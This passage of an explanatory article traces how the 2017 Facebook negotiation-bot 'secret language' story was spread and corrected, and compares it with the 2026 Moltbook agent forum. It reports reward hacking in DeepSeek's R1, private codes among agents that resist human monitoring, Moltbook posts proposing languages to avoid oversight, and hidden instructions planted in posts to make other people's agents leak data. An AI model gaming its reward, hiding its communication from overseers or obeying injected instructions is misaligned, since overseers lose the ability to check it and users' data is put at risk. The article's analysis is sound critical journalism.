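But Warwick's own case was weak. He called the exchange "the first recorded communication" of its kind, but Kottur and colleagues had published one a month earlier. In his military example, one bot asks "Why not do this" and the other answers "Yes", which anyone can understand. The danger comes from giving the bots weapons and letting them act without approval, and it would be the same if they spoke perfect English. The Facebook bots could only propose ways to divide some books, hats and balls, and the researchers could check every deal against the values they had assigned.

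Rash made the point more soberly in his advice to IT managers. He thought it was important to be able to audit the results when one AI system exchanges information with another, and for that "you need to understand what they're up to". He didn't think machines creating a language was much of a problem in itself.

Snopes asked Lewis whether letting AI systems develop their own languages was inherently dangerous. He said no. He agreed that modern systems often solve problems in ways people find hard to interpret, but said they always pursue "the goals that were given to them by people".

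Lewis's reassurance is a good answer to the idea that Bob and Alice were plotting something. Their training rewarded them only for points, and there is no evidence of any other aim. It is much weaker as a general reassurance, because the goal people give a system is not always the one they have in mind. FAIR wanted bots that could bargain with people in English, but in the early experiments it rewarded them only for the deal, and this training produced messages the researchers couldn't use. Batra's remark about unintuitive ways to maximize reward describes the same difference between the goal given and the goal intended, so it counts against Lewis's reassurance.

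DeepSeek ran into this gap too when it used another model to score how helpful R1's answers were. Training for too long on those scores could make them keep rising while R1 got worse at competitive programming. The company noticed because it had a separate test of programming ability. If a system's messages are unreadable and its developer has no independent check on its results, the developer could miss the problem.

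More recent research supports the part of Warwick's warning that concerns monitoring. According to *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), AI agents that train together for a shared reward often develop private codes, and translating them back into human language remains unreliable. Using a second AI as the reader may not solve this. Sullivan and Koller warn that even a model trained on the same tasks might be unable to follow another's reasoning, because separate training runs drift in different directions.

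*Verifiable Semantics* proposes checking agents' vocabulary in advance instead of translating their messages afterward. The method shows several agents the same events, tests whether they apply each term the same way, and restricts them to the terms that pass. This reduced disagreements by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with actual language models.

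## How the post was received and what became of the story

Batra's post became news within a day. CNBC based an article on it on 1 August, and Georgia Tech listed that article on its news pages two days later. In the listing, *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment*, Mitchell (2017) described the post as an effort to "assuage fears" and said that nothing alarming was happening in the research. He left out Batra's distinction between changing an experiment and shutting down an AI. IANS, which had helped spread the shutdown story, reported the criticism on 2 August in an article that Business Standard published.

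### The first corrections

Batra did not start the corrections. Gizmodo's, *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017), is dated 31 July, the same day as his post, and doesn't mention it. McKay had all the facts he needed from Facebook's June announcement and from what Batra and Mike Lewis had told Fast Co. Design, all public for more than two weeks. He explained that Facebook had wanted bots that could talk to people, and wrote that the company "did indeed shut down the conversation", though not in a panic. He compared the spread of the story to a game of telephone. He also copied Fast Co. Design's mistaken term "generative adversarial network".

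British newspapers ran a wave of similar stories on Tuesday, 1 August, despite the post and McKay's article. The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) quotes the Mirror's claim that "Robot intelligence is dangerous" and describes the reply by the BBC's technology reporter Chris Baraniuk. Some reports had insinuated that the bots invented a language to escape human supervision, which Batra had not addressed directly. Baraniuk thought it more likely that the networks were modifying human language to make their exchanges more successful, but added that "whether their approach worked or not was another matter".

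The Register was blunter than Gizmodo, writing on 1 August that "no AI was shut down or killed" and that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug. "Bug" isn't quite right, because the program worked as written, and the fault was that it wasn't rewarded for using English.

The Register asked two researchers from outside Facebook for comment, which few others had done. Zachary Lipton, soon to be an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the work interesting but said the bots were statistical models, "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and an intern at OpenAI, called the drift a "very general phenomenon". He said agents with a very limited task need only a very limited code, which won't have the grammar of a language unless somebody teaches the agents that grammar. His conclusion, "Natural language does not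 emerge naturally", is almost word for word the title of the guessing-game paper that Batra had co-written in June.

Lipton also partly blamed large corporate laboratories for "aggressively promoting their breakthroughs". Many of them published their own articles about AI, which he thought looked like journalism but lacked its skepticism. According to The Register, Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to plan campaigns about its advances in AI. Batra's post had criticized only the press and left out this part of the explanation. Although the laboratory could hardly have foreseen the question "Are machines taking over?", Lipton's complaint fits this case fairly well, since the phrase about the bots' language came from Facebook's own announcement.

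Snopes published its fact-check on the same day, including the statement from Lewis that supplied most of what Batra had left out. CIMPLE Explorer, a research database of fact-checks, labels the claim that Snopes examined "not credible". The claim was that "concerned" researchers had "hurriedly abandoned" the program once they realized the bots were inventing a language. This is a claim about the researchers' motive, so it fails even though Lewis confirmed in the Snopes article that the team had stopped some of its experiments.

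### Corrections that kept the shutdown

Other writers rejected the panic but still reported that Facebook had shut the bots down, and they gave a different reason for it. One example is *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart*, by Constantino, which the Washington radio station WTOP published. She writes in her first sentence that the bots "have been shut down" after they started talking in their own language. She cites Gregg Stebben, a technology correspondent, who said Facebook did this because the bots had failed at their assigned task of negotiating.

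That was not the reason, since some of the garbled exchanges had ended in deals. The problem was that people couldn't take part in them, as Constantino's own quotation from Lewis indicates. The Logical Indian concluded from the same quotation that the AI was "too dumb", but Lewis had described the kind of bot the team wanted, not how clever these bots were.

Later in the article, Stebben weakened his own reassurance by saying that people "will never achieve a state where we have absolute control of machines". He may be right, but the experiment is poor evidence for it, because the researchers changed the training and got readable English.

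Marketing-Interactive's *What actually happened with Facebook's AI bot*, written for people in advertising, handled the main point better. It said that Facebook had tuned the system rather than shut it down, and described the two stages of training. But it also passed on a new theory about Alice's repetitions, that a message seemed more persuasive the more often it contained "to me". The article gives no source for this theory, and no published test supports it.

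### Facebook's response

On 3 August, BOOM found it curious that Facebook had been "tight-lipped" and had issued no statement to calm the coverage. But two days earlier, Rash had quoted a company spokesperson in eWEEK. The spokesperson told him that the invented language wasn't what the researchers had set out to study and that it was "affecting the parameters of their study". The spokesperson also stressed that the system was experimental and not production software, meaning that it wasn't part of any product people used.

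Both accounts can be true. Facebook answered a reporter who asked, and Lewis answered Snopes, but the company seems not to have published a general correction. The most visible denial was therefore a post on a researcher's personal page, and editors had no official account to link to.

A scholarly article soon presented a reporter's account as a company statement. Natale (2018) opens *If software is narrative*, an article on the first chatbot, with the Facebook episode as an example of moral panic. He writes that Facebook reacted "by issuing a correction", which explained that it had "shut off the project" because it wanted programs that could chat with humans. He cites McKay's article in Gizmodo, but McKay was not writing for Facebook and had said that the company shut down a conversation. Lewis had expressly denied that the project was over.

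The slip is interesting because Natale writes about the stories people tell about software. He argues that people tell them because they can't see how software works, and that the stories can influence how societies govern it. He blames the 2017 episode on an unclear press release, technical misunderstanding and the media's appetite for sensation. None of these explains his own error, since he was skeptical of the story and had a careful article available, yet still described a conversation as a project.

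### The story after 2017

By November 2017, people in the field were treating the episode as a settled example of bad reporting. According to the blog post *Kind of fake news on artificial intelligence* (2017), most news stories had described an experiment that got out of control, while technology sites tried to calm readers. The claim about technology sites is only partly true. The Register and Gizmodo did correct the story, but Digital Journal and Tech Times, which also cover technology, had done much to create it.

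The Guardian returned to the episode in a 2018 article on how the media covers AI. In 2021, four years after the original headlines, USA Today checked the claim, quoted Batra's post, and rated the claim "partly false". That is milder than the database's label for the Snopes check, but a rating depends heavily on how the fact-checker words the claim.

The old version of the story was still being published about two years later. Startups Magazine's *AI can speak human, but can humans speak AI?* is undated, but it places the episode "nearly 6 years ago" and discusses ChatGPT, so it probably comes from 2023. It says that Facebook "was forced to shut down two artificial intelligence robots" and asks what will happen when the company can no longer do so. It then discusses HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses to let an astronaut disconnect it. It does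 not mention Batra, Lewis or any of the fact-checks, the first of which had been online since August 2017.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw the shutdown story and how many saw a correction. The Logical Indian wrote that the articles had "misled millions of readers" but gave no figures. People kept repeating the claim after it was corrected, but that doesn't show how many believed it in 2017 or how many changed their minds after reading Batra.

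### Moltbook and the 2026 interview

The next large wave of stories about bots with a secret language came in early 2026. On 28 January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post and people watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's messaging apps and other services so it can act for them. Within days, screenshots circulated in which agents appeared to want encrypted channels that people couldn't read. Elon Musk, whose warning about AI had helped spread the 2017 story, said this was the very early stages of "the singularity", the point at which AI moves beyond human control.

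Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, asked Batra for Fortune on 3 February how the reaction to Moltbook resembled the 2017 panic. Batra had by then left Facebook, now Meta, and co-founded Yutori, a startup that builds AI agents. He felt he was watching the same movie again. He said people wanted to "ascribe intentionality and agency to things that have perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and he thought we learn "more about ourselves than the bots" from such episodes. He attributed this urge to a wish to find meaning and to "see another being".

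In his 2017 post, Batra had blamed clickbait rather than offering this diagnosis. An earlier example is ELIZA, the chatbot in Natale's article, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA mostly turned a user's statements back into questions, and Weizenbaum wanted it to show that a computer can give an illusion of intelligence. But some of the stories people told about it encouraged the belief that machines understand language as humans do.

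But Kahn himself noted that a mechanistic explanation doesn't make a system harmless. Agents on Moltbook could use software tools on their owners' computers and across the internet. He wrote that if an agent imitates a plot and can carry it out, the difference between imitating and plotting "may become somewhat moot".

Kahn also thought the two cases had different causes. Bob and Alice drifted from English while reinforcement learning was changing them. The models on Moltbook had finished training, so nothing they posted changed their weights. He suggested that an agent asks for a private channel because its training data contains so much science fiction and so many Reddit threads that this is a likely thing for a bot to write on such a forum. This explanation is plausible, and it explains why the requests were in plain English. But fixed weights don't entirely rule out a shared code, since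 a language model can pick up a convention from the messages it reads. Kahn noted that one bot's post about consciousness could prompt others to write more of the same.

Batra added that the training data would include the coverage of his own experiment. He called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, the exaggerated reports of 2017 may have helped produce the posts that alarmed people in 2026. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to separate the effect of those reports from the effect of decades of fiction about rebellious machines.

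Kahn's own account of 2017 corrects the record by saying that Facebook didn't act out of fear and that the research continued, but it also presents the old counting theory as fact. He translates Bob's line "i i can i i i everything else" as a request for three items, with the rest going to Alice. The line has five i's, so the translation works only if the two before "can" don't count.

It was also unclear how many of the posts the agents had written on their own. Batra said he didn't know how much prompting lay behind particular posts. Kahn reported that a researcher had traced three of the most viral screenshots about private communication. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. But in a study published in October 2026, Beltoft and colleagues analyzed more than 500 Moltbook posts that did propose new languages, either to save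 on text or to avoid human oversight, though the number of posts doesn't show who prompted them.

Batra was much more worried about security. He said there was "no way" he would put OpenClaw on a personal device and called it "a security nightmare". His startup was also building a personal agent, so OpenClaw was close to a rival product, but other people's findings supported him. According to Kahn, one analysis found that 2.6% of Moltbook posts contained hidden instructions meant to make other people's agents do harmful things, such as expose private data. The security firm Wiz found an open database with 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million keys that programs use to log in to online services. The database also held private messages, which an outsider could have read without breaking any code. Meta bought Moltbook five weeks after the interview.

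Kahn's article ended with a warning about future agents. He introduced it as something Batra said but gave it entirely in his own words, so it is unclear how much of it is Batra's. Some researchers want to use far more reinforcement learning in training, possibly with agents that keep learning as they work. Kahn thought it quite likely that such agents, if they had to cooperate, might develop private signals that people would struggle to monitor. He cited work by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI, whose agents invented signals to coordinate their movements. BOOM dates their report to March 2017, three months before Facebook's paper.

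Kahn contrasted these future agents with current language models, which he said learn "only a tiny bit through reinforcement learning". That may be a fair description of how much material each stage of training uses, but it understates what reinforcement learning can do. A year before the interview, it had made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at mathematics but had also made its written working hard to read, and Sullivan and Koller later found extra drift in two of their three small models. In both cases, each model worked alone on problems with a known answer. Whether agents trained this way would also develop signals for each other depends on whether their developers train them together and whether the reward keeps them to a language people can read.
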